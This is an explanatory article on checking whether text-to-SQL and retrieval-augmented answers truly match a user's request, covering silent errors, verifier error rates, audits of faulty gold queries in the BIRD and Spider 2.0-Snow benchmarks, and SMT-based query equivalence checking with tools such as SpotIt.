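# Verifying that retrieved results match a natural-language request

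## What it means for a result to match a request

A natural-language interface lets a person ask for information in ordinary words and returns a result from a database or a collection of documents. The request is what the person wants to know, including what they mean but do not say. The result may be a number, a table, a set of documents or a written reply. Most such systems now rely on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate new text.

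Text-to-SQL systems have become accurate, but many of their remaining mistakes look like correct results. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu and Choi (2026) trained an LLM that scored 93.0 and 94.2 per cent on two expert-corrected versions of BIRD Mini-Dev, a standard test, using a majority vote over 16 attempts. The usual human benchmark is 92.96 per cent, measured on a related BIRD test set. A query with a misspelled column name stops with an error message, but one that adds up the wrong column still returns a plausible number. This is a silent error, a result that arrives without an error message but does not answer the request. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* that people tend to accept such data and act on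 it because it is plausible.

### Two routes from a request to a result

Text-to-SQL is the usual way to answer a natural-language request for data in tables. An LLM takes the request and a description of the tables and columns (the schema) and writes a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The database runs the query and returns rows.

The usual method for documents is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers a request using documents fetched for it. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline of the kind companies use. Their software cuts the documents into passages and stores a numerical representation of each one. It then fetches the passages whose representations are closest to the request's, reorders them with a second language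 model, and passes the best to the LLM that writes the answer.

A system can misunderstand a request before it touches any data. A request for last month's best product may mean best by revenue or best by units sold. The checker in *TraceSQL* (Shukla, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests a question for eight kinds of ambiguity, including an unclear measure, entity or period. Plain words can also be misread. *Text-to-SQL as Dual-State Reasoning* (2025) describes a failure in which the model interpreted "frequency" as how often a text occurred in files, whereas the benchmark's expected answer was the number of distinct pairs of code repository and programming language associated with the text.

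Next the system has to choose which tables and columns to use from a database, or which passages from a document collection. Leung and colleagues asked their system why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer referred to the Philippines only as "the country", so the search gave it a low score, and the reply cited location, climate and topography instead.

Even when the LLM has the right material, it can write a wrong query or answer. A query may join two tables incorrectly or use "or" where the request meant "and", and a written answer may combine facts about two different people. The LLM may also do the work correctly but show the user the wrong part of the result. In the error analysis in *MCI-SQL* (2026), mistakes at the output stage were typically wrong columns, and Alrashed and colleagues describe queries that checked lap times but did not return them.

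The share of errors from each cause depends on the system and the test. In *Text-to-SQL as Dual-State Reasoning*, which analysed 121 questions, misunderstood intent made up about 26 per cent of the errors and faulty query logic about 27 per cent, though an early misreading often led to the wrong tables later. For documents, Leung and colleagues used an automatic classifier to sort 832 wrong answers by the stage responsible. Cutting up the text, fetching passages and writing the answer each accounted for roughly 30 per cent, and reordering the passages for 7 per cent. These shares are rough because the classifier agreed with human annotators about the stage only 58 per cent of the time. Still, it attributed only 34 of the 832 mainly to fabricated content, the error that gets most of the public attention.

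### One request, two queries

Suppose a shop owner asks, "How many customers ordered in March?" The shop's table of orders has five rows.

| order_id | customer_id | order_date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 2026-02-27 |
| 2 | 17 | 2026-03-03 |
| 3 | 22 | 2026-03-09 |
| 4 | 31 | 2026-03-18 |
| 5 | 22 | 2026-04-02 |

An LLM might plausibly write either of these:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(customer_id) FROM orders
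WHERE order_date BETWEEN '2026-03-01' AND '2026-03-31';

SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id) FROM orders
WHERE order_date BETWEEN '2026-03-01' AND '2026-03-31';
```

The two queries differ by one word. According to *Built-in Aggregate Functions*, a manual page for the database program SQLite, DISTINCT removes duplicates before counting, and without it COUNT returns the number of values that are not empty. So COUNT(customer_id) counts orders, and COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id) counts customers. The March orders, 2, 3 and 4, belong to three different people, so both queries return 3.

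If the date of order 5 is changed from 2 April to 28 March, customer 22 has two orders in March. COUNT(customer_id) then returns 4, while COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id) still returns 3, which is the right answer. COUNT(customer_id) was already the wrong query before the change, but its result was only wrong once a customer had ordered twice in the month.

This also happens with real data. Alrashed and colleagues found a test question about the number of cities in Orange County, Virginia, whose official answer used COUNT(city). That query works for Orange County, where no city appears twice, but it would overcount in Loudoun County, where the same table has 36 rows and only 16 different cities. Zhu and Choi report that a model trained on uncorrected examples applied DISTINCT properly in only 5 of the 30 problems that required it.

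### What a check can test

The weakest check on a query is whether it runs. Both of the shop's queries run on either version of the table, so this check cannot distinguish between them.

Comparing results with a reference is a good deal stronger. A benchmark, a shared test set on which researchers compare systems, comes with a gold query for each question: human-written SQL that the benchmark treats as the correct answer. Execution accuracy is the share of generated queries whose results equal the gold query's results on the benchmark's database. For $N$ questions, with generated query $x_i$, gold query $x_i^*$ and database $D_i$,

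$$\text{execution accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{Exec}(x_i, D_i) = \text{Exec}(x_i^*, D_i)\right]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the two results are equal and 0 otherwise. If the gold query is COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id), then COUNT(customer_id) scores 1 on the original five rows and 0 after a single date changes.

Zhu and Choi measured how often results match by luck. They took queries whose results had matched the gold query's during training and used a program to test whether the two queries agreed on every database up to a limited size. On average, 32.8 per cent of the matching queries were not equivalent to the gold query. One averaged the prices of single items where the gold query averaged order totals, and it matched because each of the customer's orders contained only one item. The figure comes from one model during training and may not hold for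 a finished system, but it did not fall as the model improved.

Even deciding whether two results are equal requires a rule. BIRD compares them as sets. Zhu and Choi note that this goes wrong when a question asks for any two papers by an author, since many different pairs would be right, and when it asks for a ranked list, since a set has no order. A mismatch also doesn't prove that the generated query is wrong. According to *SpotIt* (2025), the question may be ambiguous or the gold query may contain a mistake.

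Documents require other tests. Suppose a customer of the same shop asks, "Can I return the jacket I bought in the sale?" The system fetches the returns page and replies, "You can return items within 30 days if you have the receipt." This correctly states the shop's general policy and appears word for word on the page. The answer is therefore faithful, meaning that the retrieved text supports every claim in it. The page is also relevant, since it bears on the request. But the customer still does not know whether the jacket can be returned, because the page does not mention sale items. Leung and colleagues saw the same problem in their own system. When they asked for the facts of a defendant's crimes, it replied with the verdict and the sentence.

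The page lacks sufficiency, which means it doesn't contain enough information to answer the request. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define a question $Q$ with retrieved text $C$ as having sufficient context if and only if there is some answer $A'$ that is plausible for $Q$ given the information in $C$. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a running system can use it. However, sufficient text can be wrong. An outdated page that allows returns of sale items would pass, and an answer taken from it would be false even though it was relevant and faithful to the page.

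Sufficiency is also a property of the whole set of passages. Suppose one page states that goods with a yellow label can't be returned, and another states that all sale jackets have a yellow label. It takes both pages to establish that a sale jacket can't be returned. *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) therefore warns against scoring passages one at a time and keeping the best score, since one passage that looks supportive can hide the fact that another necessary passage is missing. It sorts cases into supported, refuted and insufficient, because text that contradicts an answer is a different problem from text that doesn't address it.

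Completeness is a stricter requirement, met only when the system returns everything that satisfies the request. If the customer asks which goods are not returnable and the shop lists exceptions on three pages, a system that finds only two of the pages can produce a plausible list that omits the exceptions on the third. Even retrieving all three pages would not guarantee a complete answer. In *Decompose, Estimate, Select* (2026), an idealised selection of documents reached a recall score of 0.888, against 0.799 for the method under test, but the answers written from it were not correspondingly more complete.

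Finally, a result has to match the user's intent. The shop owner may have meant March of last year, or may not count a cancelled order as an order. COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id) would then return a wrong answer too, and a comparison with a gold query would not reveal the error if the person who wrote that query had interpreted the request as the system did. Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, treat every evaluation as a stand-in for the searcher's own judgement. They observe that intent is rarely visible from outside and that searchers cannot always put it into words. Asking users whether they are satisfied does not establish that a result is right, since they can be satisfied with incorrect answers and dissatisfied with correct ones. The best available judge is the person who had the need and knows the subject, but even that person can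 be inconsistent. Thomas and colleagues cite an experiment in which assessors who saw two nearly identical documents agreed with themselves only 76 to 85 per cent of the time.

### Checking with a reference and without one

Execution accuracy is suited to benchmarks because each benchmark question comes with a gold query. The shop owner has no gold query, and would have little need for the system if they did. A system in use therefore needs a verifier, which is a procedure that accepts or rejects a candidate query or answer without seeing a reference answer.

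Some verifiers apply fixed rules. The one in *PV-SQL* (2026) checks the syntax, runs the query, and then looks for SQL that the question's wording calls for. For example, "unique", "distinct" or "different" calls for DISTINCT or GROUP BY. The shop owner's question contains none of those words, so a rule based on them would accept COUNT(customer_id). Other verifiers use an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to grade another system's output. An LLM judge counts as a verifier only if its prompt leaves out the reference answer; if the prompt includes the gold query, the judge is a benchmarking tool. Shukla and colleagues use gold queries to label their verifier's training examples, but withhold those queries when the verifier makes its decisions.

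Measuring a verifier does take a reference, because somebody has to know which results were wrong. Two rates describe its mistakes:

$$\text{false acceptance rate} = \frac{\text{wrong results accepted}}{\text{all wrong results}}$$

$$\text{false rejection rate} = \frac{\text{correct results rejected}}{\text{all correct results}}$$

If the system withholds whatever the verifier rejects, users also care about coverage, the share of requests the system answers, and selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are correct.

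How far users can trust the results a verifier accepts depends on the accuracy of the retrieval system as well as on the verifier's error rates. Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 requests right, and a verifier accepts 8 of the 20 wrong results and rejects 8 of the 80 correct ones. Its false acceptance rate is 40 per cent and its false rejection rate is 10 per cent. Users see 80 results, of which 72 are correct, so coverage is 80 per cent and selective accuracy is 90 per cent. If the system gets only 50 of 100 requests right, a verifier with the same error rates accepts 45 correct results and 20 wrong ones, and selective accuracy drops to 69 per cent.

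When two people, or a person and an LLM judge, grade the same results, researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which measures their agreement after removing the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each grade. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level.

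Mistakes in the reference answers carry over into all of these measures except coverage and kappa. Alrashed and colleagues labelled their test cases by execution accuracy, so when a verifier rejected a faulty gold query, that counted as a false rejection.

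## Wrong reference answers in two text-to-SQL benchmarks

Faulty gold queries are common even in the most widely used benchmarks. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) audited examples from two of these benchmarks and found errors in more than half of the examples they checked. Each example consists of a question, a gold query and sometimes a hint.

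One of the two benchmarks is BIRD, which had about 100 systems on its public leaderboard in October 2025. Its final test questions are secret, so researchers do most of their own testing on a development set of 1,534 examples. The audit covered Mini-Dev, an official subset with 498 distinct examples. The other benchmark, Spider 2.0-Snow, uses the commercial database system Snowflake and much larger databases, which average 812 columns. Only 121 of its 547 examples have public gold queries, and the audit covered all of those.

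### How the audit worked

The audit began with SAR-Agent (SQL Annotation Reviewer), a program built on OpenAI's o3 model. It receives the question, hint, gold query and schema, and can run its own queries on the database. It writes a small query to test one aspect of the gold query, then uses the result to choose the next test, for up to 30 rounds. It then reports whether the question is ambiguous and whether the gold query is correct, with reasons and a suggested replacement.

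In the January 2026 preprint of the same paper, Jin and Zhu (2026) print one run in full. The question was what percentage of cards without power are in French. SAR-Agent counted 31,053 cards without power. Joining them to the translations table raised the count to 128,569, because a card appears once for each language it has. Of the 31,053 cards, 14,892 had a French translation, so the right answer is about 48 per cent. The gold query divided by the number of rows instead of the number of cards and returned 13 per cent.

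People made the final decision on each example that SAR-Agent flagged. Two of the paper's four authors independently checked every flagged example, running further queries and looking up definitions, and all four discussed the cases where those two disagreed. They then searched other examples on the same databases for the same mistakes. For BIRD, they also added 161 faulty examples that SQL experts at Arcwise had published in 2024.

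SAR-Agent flagged 274 of the BIRD examples, and the authors confirmed 228 of them, a precision of 83 per cent. On Spider they confirmed 70 of 79, or 89 per cent. In total, 263 of 498 BIRD examples (52.8 per cent) and 76 of 121 Spider examples (62.8 per cent) were faulty. SAR-Agent had found 138 of the 161 errors identified by Arcwise, so 23 of the BIRD total came only from Arcwise. The remaining 12 must have come from the authors' own search for repeated mistakes. Checking an example cost $0.44 on BIRD and $1.11 on Spider.

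SAR-Agent is in effect a verifier that checks the gold query. It missed 35 of the 263 known errors in BIRD, a false acceptance rate of 13 per cent. At most 46 of its flags fell on the 235 examples with no known error, so its false rejection rate was no more than 20 per cent. The 13 per cent is probably an underestimate, because nobody systematically reviewed the examples that SAR-Agent passed. An error that both SAR-Agent and Arcwise missed was therefore unlikely to be counted.

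In a later study from the same research group, Zhu and Choi ran the same reviewer, SAR-Agent, on about 2,500 BIRD training examples, but had an expert study each example before reading the reviewer's report. Precision was 90.6 per cent, but recall, the share of the errors that the reviewer found, was only 24.5 per cent. Recall was higher on Mini-Dev, at about 46 per cent or more, because the reviewer had 228 confirmed finds and there were only 498 examples. The training data may contain different errors, and the experts in the later study may have found more of them because they used a long checklist that included ties, duplicates and missing values. Either way, a flag from SAR-Agent is good evidence of an error, but the absence of a flag is weak evidence that an example is correct.

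### Four kinds of error

Some gold queries contradict the question. Two BIRD questions ask for values strictly between two limits, but their gold queries use BETWEEN, which includes the limits. A careful reader can catch this by comparing the query with the question.

Other errors come from misreading the data. Five BIRD questions are about schools in California, but the database has rows for both schools and school districts. The rtype column distinguishes them, but the gold queries don't filter on it, so their results mix the two. BIRD's description of the table had labelled that column "unuseful".

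Annotators also got the subject matter wrong. One question asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 to 12. Its hint equates those grades with K-12, so the gold query ranks the schools by K-12 enrolment, which includes kindergarten.

In the remaining group, the question itself is ambiguous. One question about medical records asks for the doctor's diagnosis, but two tables have a diagnosis column, and neither the question nor the hint indicates which to use. Jin and colleagues also count a question as ambiguous if it leaves the required output format unclear. Seven Spider questions are included because their gold queries delete quotation marks from the output, which the questions don't ask for, so a system that leaves the marks in gets no credit.

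| Kind of error | BIRD Mini-Dev (263 faulty examples) | Spider 2.0-Snow (76 faulty examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Query contradicts the question | 77 (29.3%) | 37 (48.7%) |
| Query misreads the data | 152 (57.8%) | 44 (57.9%) |
| Wrong domain knowledge | 28 (10.6%) | 9 (11.8%) |
| Ambiguous question | 78 (29.7%) | 18 (23.7%) |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because one example can have several errors.

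Misread data accounts for the largest group of errors in both benchmarks, and comparing the question with the SQL will not find them. This is partly a matter of definition, since Jin and colleagues assigned an error to the first group if they could see it without opening the database. But these errors also depend on facts about the data that appear in neither the question nor the SQL. The query about French cards is wrong because the translations table has several rows per card. A query for the budget of a student club's event is wrong because one event can have several budget rows, which the query needs to add up. Both queries look correct to a person or an LLM judge who sees only the question and the SQL.

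The domain-knowledge errors are more open to dispute because they depend on which definition the auditor accepts. Five BIRD questions about Formula 1 concern drivers who finished a race. The gold queries leave out drivers with a status such as "+1 Lap", which means they ended one lap behind the winner. Jin and Zhu's preprint counts all such drivers as finishers, while the published version counts only those who covered at least 90 per cent of the winner's distance. Both versions list the same five gold queries as wrong, but the two definitions do not always give the same corrected answer.

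### Why published error rates for BIRD differ

Other audits of BIRD have arrived at quite different figures. Besides Arcwise's audit, a 2024 study by Wretblad and colleagues examined questions on financial data, and *MCI-SQL* manually corrected the whole development set. Jin and colleagues also checked a random sample of 100 examples from that set for an experiment on leaderboards.

| Audit | Examples checked | Share with errors |
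|---|---|---|
| Arcwise | 498 in Mini-Dev | 32.3% |
| Wretblad and colleagues | Financial questions | 49% |
| Jin and colleagues | 498 in Mini-Dev | 52.8% |
| Jin and colleagues | 100 from the development set | 48% |
| *MCI-SQL* | All 1,534 in the development set | 26.9% |
| Zhu and Choi | About 2,500 training examples | 61.1% |

The estimates differ partly because they are based on different examples. According to Zhu and Choi, Wretblad and colleagues found errors in 15 to 49 per cent of examples, depending on the database. The 49 per cent figure therefore describes the database with the highest error rate, not BIRD as a whole.

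Jin and colleagues examined the same 498 examples as Arcwise, so the choice of examples cannot explain the gap between 32.3 and 52.8 per cent. The later audit started from the 161 examples Arcwise had found faulty and added 102. The difference therefore comes from a longer search and perhaps a stricter standard.

The gap between 26.9 and 48 per cent is also too large to be sampling error. Both figures describe the development set, and 48 errors in a random sample of 100 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 38 to 58 per cent. But the two studies counted errors differently. The ten graduate students who corrected the data for *MCI-SQL* left a gold query unchanged whenever the better query returned the same result on BIRD's database. Under that rule, the shop owner's COUNT(customer_id) would have stayed in the benchmark as long as no customer had ordered twice in March. Jin and colleagues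 count such a query as an error.

Of the 263 faulty Mini-Dev examples, 78 have an ambiguous question, and some of those also have another error. The other 185 are faulty for reasons other than ambiguity. So someone who considers ambiguity a normal part of language rather than an error would still find at least 37 per cent of Mini-Dev faulty.

The share of gold queries that need replacing is smaller still. Jin and colleagues released two corrected versions of Mini-Dev, and Zhu and Choi count the changes in each. The version that also repairs questions and hints has 132 changed gold queries (26.5 per cent), while the version that leaves the questions and hints uncorrected has only 80 (16.1 per cent). The 52.8 per cent figure is therefore the share of examples in which the auditors found something wrong with the question, the hint or the query, not the share of BIRD's official answers that are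 false.

### What the errors did to the leaderboard

To see whether the errors affect comparisons between systems, Jin and colleagues corrected their random sample of 100 development examples and re-tested 16 open-source systems from the leaderboard. They changed 48 examples, writing 41 new gold queries and rewriting 19 questions and 17 hints. In six cases they also altered the database so that wrong queries would no longer match by coincidence.

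Execution accuracy rose for 12 systems and fell for four. On average, the corrections turned 16.4 of a system's answers from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong. The largest gain went to CHESS, a system that tests its candidate queries before choosing one. It rose from 62 to 81 per cent and from seventh place to a tie for first. Three other systems moved nine places, one up and two down. The table shows these four systems, the original leader Contextual-SQL, and GenaSQL, which tied with CHESS for first place. Its last column is for a version in which people corrected only the gold queries:

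| System | Original | Fully corrected | Only gold queries corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 73% (1st) | 71% (7th) | 69% (13th) |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71% (2nd) | 69% (11th) | 71% (7th) |
| GSR | 66% (4th) | 68% (13th) | 75% (3rd) |
| GenaSQL | 64% (6th) | 81% (1st) | 75% (3rd) |
| CHESS | 62% (7th) | 81% (1st) | 80% (1st) |
| MAC-SQL | 58% (14th) | 75% (5th) | 70% (10th) |

CHESS gained mainly because the benchmark had marked correct queries as wrong. In 12 cases, correcting only the gold query changed CHESS's mark from wrong to right, and in 11 of these CHESS's original query already matched the new gold query. In five of the 12, the annotators had left out DISTINCT when counting.

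The same error can also raise a system's score, as it did for OpenSearch-SQL. *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, a shorter and earlier version of the study by Jin, Choi and colleagues, examines six OpenSearch-SQL answers that went from correct to incorrect when only the gold query changed. In four of them, the system had been marked correct because it omitted DISTINCT, just as the annotators had. This is worse than random noise in the scores because it gives developers a reason to build systems that copy the annotators' habits.

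Jin and colleagues measure the change in order with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The ranking of systems on the 100 uncorrected examples had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full uncorrected development set, but only 0.32 with the ranking on the same 100 examples after correction. If 100 examples were too few to rank the systems, the 0.85 should have been low too.

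### How much 100 examples can show about ranks

A hundred examples are enough to show that CHESS benefited from the corrections. They changed 30 of its marks, 26 upwards and four downwards. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split that lopsided would occur less than once in ten thousand tries. The evidence that correction made four other systems worse is much weaker. OpenSearch-SQL gained ten marks and lost 14, and SFT CodeS-15B, whose score fell the most, from 56 to 52 per cent, gained nine and lost 13. Differences this small could easily be chance.

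Exact ranks are even less certain. On the uncorrected examples, the systems from third to sixteenth place all scored between 56 and 67 per cent. A score of 62 per cent on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 9.5 points either way. Comparing two systems is more precise than this when both are tested on the same questions, because neither gets an easier set. But suppose two systems get different marks on 20 of the 100 questions. One of them would have to be right on at least 15 of those 20, a ten-point lead, for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. In the original ranking, only one point separates third place from fourth, and three points separate seventh from twelfth.

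Some of the movement doesn't come from the corrections. CHESS gained a net 22 points on the corrected examples, but its total score rose by only 19, so it must have lost three points on examples whose question, hint and gold query had stayed the same. OpenSearch-SQL gained two points on such unchanged examples. The most likely reason is that a language model does not write the same query on every run. Two or three points are enough to move a system several places in the middle of this ranking, where scores are close.

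The correlation of 0.32 is also imprecise. With 16 systems, the data are compatible with a true correlation from about −0.2 to 0.7, so this result doesn't show that correcting the reference answers leaves almost nothing of the original ranking.

Jin and Zhu report full results for different kinds of correction, which help separate the robust findings from the fragile ones. CHESS tied for first in one of the four corrected versions and came first outright in the other three. Contextual-SQL, originally first, placed seventh or lower in all four. GSR fell from fourth to thirteenth under full correction, but rose to third when either people or SAR-Agent corrected only the gold queries. Its fall therefore depends on the rewritten questions and hints. GSR's score still rose by two points under full correction, but other systems gained more.

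A larger set of examples offers some support. On the 412 development examples that the *MCI-SQL* team corrected, the team's own system scored 44.7 per cent before the corrections and 65.8 per cent after them, while a competing model, Arctic-Text2SQL-R1-7B, rose only from 42.0 to 43.9 per cent. The gap between the two grew from 2.7 points to 21.9. But the team began the corrections while evaluating its own system, so its choices may have favoured that system's interpretations of the questions.

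These results do not give a reliable current ranking, because most of the 16 systems used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, or smaller open models. OpenSearch-SQL finished eleventh in the 100-example test, but when Zhu and Choi ran it with the newer GPT-5.2 on the corrected versions of Mini-Dev, it was the strongest of the earlier open-source systems they compared.

### What the maintainers have corrected since

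In September 2023, BIRD's maintainers wrote on the benchmark's website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, that they had checked every case in the development set and fixed all the errors they found. GPT-4's score rose from 46.35 to 49.15 per cent as a result. Arcwise found 161 faulty examples in its audit the following year.

The maintainers made more revisions in 2025. On 4 July they updated Mini-Dev (BIRD, 2025), of which Jin and colleagues had audited the first version. In November they released a new version of the full development set. According to the release notes (BIRD, 2025), a team that included five PhD researchers, experienced engineers and master's students reviewed all the examples, rewrote unclear questions, revised hints and corrected gold queries. The notes list new scores, led by a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 68.97 per cent, but give no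 scores on the old version and no estimate of how many errors remain. They also describe ambiguity as inherent in natural language. The maintainers plan to add a setting in which a system can ask the user what a question means, so they intend to keep some of the ambiguity that Jin and colleagues count as error and test systems on it.

In July 2025, Spider's maintainers rewrote 71 of the 121 questions that have public gold queries. Jin and Zhu compared the two versions and found that the error rate had dropped only from 66.1 to 62.8 per cent, and that the rewriting had introduced new errors in six examples. One revised question asks for the percentage of motorcyclist fatalities but defines it as the number of deaths divided by the number of collisions. Since one collision can kill several people, the result could exceed 100 per cent. The maintainers also updated the gold queries on 29 October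 2025. The audit used the queries from 20 August, so its 62.8 per cent figure predates that update.

Researchers don't always move to the new data. The *MCI-SQL* paper, dated March 2026, still describes BIRD's revised development set as unreleased, and its team corrected the original set separately. Scores are comparable only if they come from the same version of the data, and a BIRD score can now come from the original development set, the maintainers' revision or the *MCI-SQL* team's version. Mini-Dev also has several versions.

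## Searching for a database on which two queries disagree

The shop's two queries returned the same number until a customer ordered twice in March. *SpotIt*, by Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, describes a program of the same name that looks for such coincidental matches. Given a generated query and a gold query, it searches for a small database on which their results differ.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics*, tested queries against changed business definitions, such as whether a refund paid in February reduces sales for February or for January, when the customer bought the goods. If nobody has had a refund yet, both definitions give the same figure for January. In 144 of the test cases the query did not implement the requested definition, but in 63 of these it still returned the right answer on the current data. The team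 wrote the definitions and data for the study, so the share in real companies may be quite different.

### From two queries to a set of constraints

SpotIt extends VeriEQL, a checker that He, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *VeriEQL* (2024). VeriEQL translates both queries into logical constraints and passes them to an SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories"), a program that looks for values satisfying all the constraints at once. Klopfenstein and colleagues explain the translation with a table R, which has a column of whole numbers called id, and two queries:

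```sql
SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 1;
SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 2;
```

Suppose that R has a single row. Instead of trying particular numbers in it, VeriEQL represents the row's id by a variable, $x$. Each query can return at most one row. Let $a$ be the value in the first query's result and $b$ the value in the second's, and let $\text{Del}_1$ and $\text{Del}_2$ mean that the respective result is empty. The queries then become

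$$(x > 1 \to (a = x \wedge \neg\text{Del}_1)) \wedge (x \le 1 \to \text{Del}_1)$$

$$(x > 2 \to (b = x \wedge \neg\text{Del}_2)) \wedge (x \le 2 \to \text{Del}_2)$$

The first line means that the first query returns $x$ if $x$ is greater than 1 and nothing otherwise. The last constraint requires the two results to differ. If $x$ is 1 or less, both results are empty, and if $x$ is 3 or more, both queries return $x$. Only $x = 2$ satisfies all the constraints, because the first query then returns 2 and the second returns nothing. A table with one row whose id is 2 is therefore a counterexample to the queries' equivalence.

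Realistic queries produce far larger formulas. *Bound to be Complete* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of benchmark queries with 29 syntax elements between them. The usual encoding turns the pair into a formula with 2,916 elements when each table has one row, and 18,001 when each has three. The paper's checker, SQLution, uses a function for each query that gives the number of times any possible row appears in the result, then uses a solver to find a row on which the two functions differ. In the best case, this cut the checking time from 802 milliseconds to 11.

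The translation also has to cover the SQL that people use. VeriEQL stored a date as one whole number, which is enough to compare two dates but not to extract the year. SpotIt uses three numbers, for year, month and day, with constraints for month lengths and leap years. This and similar additions raised the share of queries that SpotIt could translate for CSC-32B, the highest-scoring system in the study, from 84.83 to 94.88 per cent.

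### What a size limit can establish

SpotIt tests bounded equivalence. Two queries are equivalent up to a bound $K$ if they return the same results on every database that fits the schema and has at most $K$ rows in each table:

$$Q_1 \simeq_K Q_2 \iff Q_1(D) = Q_2(D) \text{ for every } D \text{ with at most } K \text{ rows per table}$$

The limit exists because query equivalence is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can correctly determine, for every pair of SQL queries, whether the two agree on every possible database. Proving that two queries differ is easier, because one database on which they disagree is enough.

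Small databases reveal most of the differences that SpotIt can find. When Klopfenstein and colleagues varied $K$ from 1 to 7 on CSC-32B's queries, the number of counterexamples rose sharply between 1 and 2 and hardly at all after 3. Two March orders by the same customer are enough to separate the shop's two queries. But some differences need more rows. A query for customers with at least ten orders and a query for customers with more than ten agree on every table of orders with nine rows or fewer, so SpotIt would find no difference between them with $K = 5$.

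SpotIt's constraints also only approximate how a database program behaves. Suppose a query asks for the most viewed post, and two posts have empty view counts. The database program has to put one of them first, and the solver's model may put the other first. SpotIt therefore runs both queries on each counterexample in SQLite and discards the counterexample if the results match. Between 93 and 96 per cent of the counterexamples passed this test, depending on the text-to-SQL system.

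A finding of equivalence has no such safeguard. An and Rigger (2026), in *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation*, report that VeriEQL treated two queries as equivalent when one selected rows with name = 'a' and the other used name = 'a' OR name2 = 'b'. It also found two queries for an average age equivalent, one using AVG and the other dividing the sum by the count. For ages 20 and 21, both return 20.5 in MySQL. In SQLite, AVG returns 20.5 but the division returns 20, because SQLite drops the fraction when it divides whole numbers. VeriEQL's result is therefore wrong for SQLite, the database program that BIRD uses. A counterexample confirmed in SQLite is solid evidence that two queries differ, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that they agree, even on small databases.

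### Ten systems on BIRD

Klopfenstein and colleagues obtained the queries that ten text-to-SQL systems had written for 1,533 questions in BIRD's development set. They ran SpotIt, with $K = 5$, only on queries that had passed BIRD's official test, so a system's score could fall but not rise. If one system's query and the gold query returned different results on a database, they then tried that database on the other systems' queries for the same question. The table shows the six systems with the highest official scores.

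| System | Official test | SpotIt | SpotIt with cross-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-32B | 71.32% (1st) | 58.80% (3rd) | 57.82% (4th) |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.53% (2nd) | 59.84% (1st) | 59.13% (1st) |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.36% (3rd) | 55.87% (6th) | 55.02% (6th) |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.23% (4th) | 59.45% (2nd) | 59.00% (2nd) |
| CSC-7B | 69.17% (5th) | 58.54% (4th) | 57.95% (3rd) |
| RSL-SQL | 67.67% (6th) | 56.58% (5th) | 55.80% (5th) |

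Across all ten systems, accuracy fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points, or by 10.2 to 14.3 with cross-checking. CSC-32B lost 13.5 points with cross-checking because 207 of its queries matched the gold query on BIRD's database but not on some other small database. For each system, SpotIt found a counterexample in less than four seconds on average. The new ranking matters less than the drop, since only 1.3 points, or 20 questions, separate first place from fourth. The true drop may be larger, because a query keeps its official mark if SpotIt cannot translate it or runs out of time.

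### Which query was wrong

To find out which query was at fault, Klopfenstein and colleagues examined the counterexamples for a random sample of 50 of CSC-32B's queries. They judged the main cause to be a faulty gold query in 64 per cent of cases, a faulty generated query in 26 per cent and an ambiguous question in 10 per cent. If the sample is typical, CSC-32B's mistakes account for only about 3.5 of the 13.5 points it lost, although with 50 cases the figure could plausibly be from 2 to 5.

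One of the faulty gold queries was meant to find the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain antibody. The normal results are "-" and "+-", and the annotator excluded them with this condition:

```sql
WHERE T2.rnp != '-' OR '+-'
```

The gold query's condition excludes "-" but lets "+-" through, because SQLite applies the comparison only to the first value and treats the text '+-' on its own as false. On BIRD's database, the gold query still returned the same birth date as a correct query. SpotIt's counterexample is a database with one patient, whose result is "+-".

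All ten systems wrote queries that differed from this gold query. The same happened on 36 questions where every system had passed the official test. The team reviewed these and found 31 faulty gold queries, three ambiguous questions and two errors by the systems. So when all ten systems match the gold query on BIRD's data but differ from it on another database, the gold query is the first thing to check.

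Klopfenstein and colleagues extend this reasoning to 294 questions on the official test that CSC-32B and at least eight of the other nine systems failed. If faulty gold queries caused these failures too, even a perfect system could not score much above 80 per cent. This is more speculative, since every system can also fail a question because it is hard.

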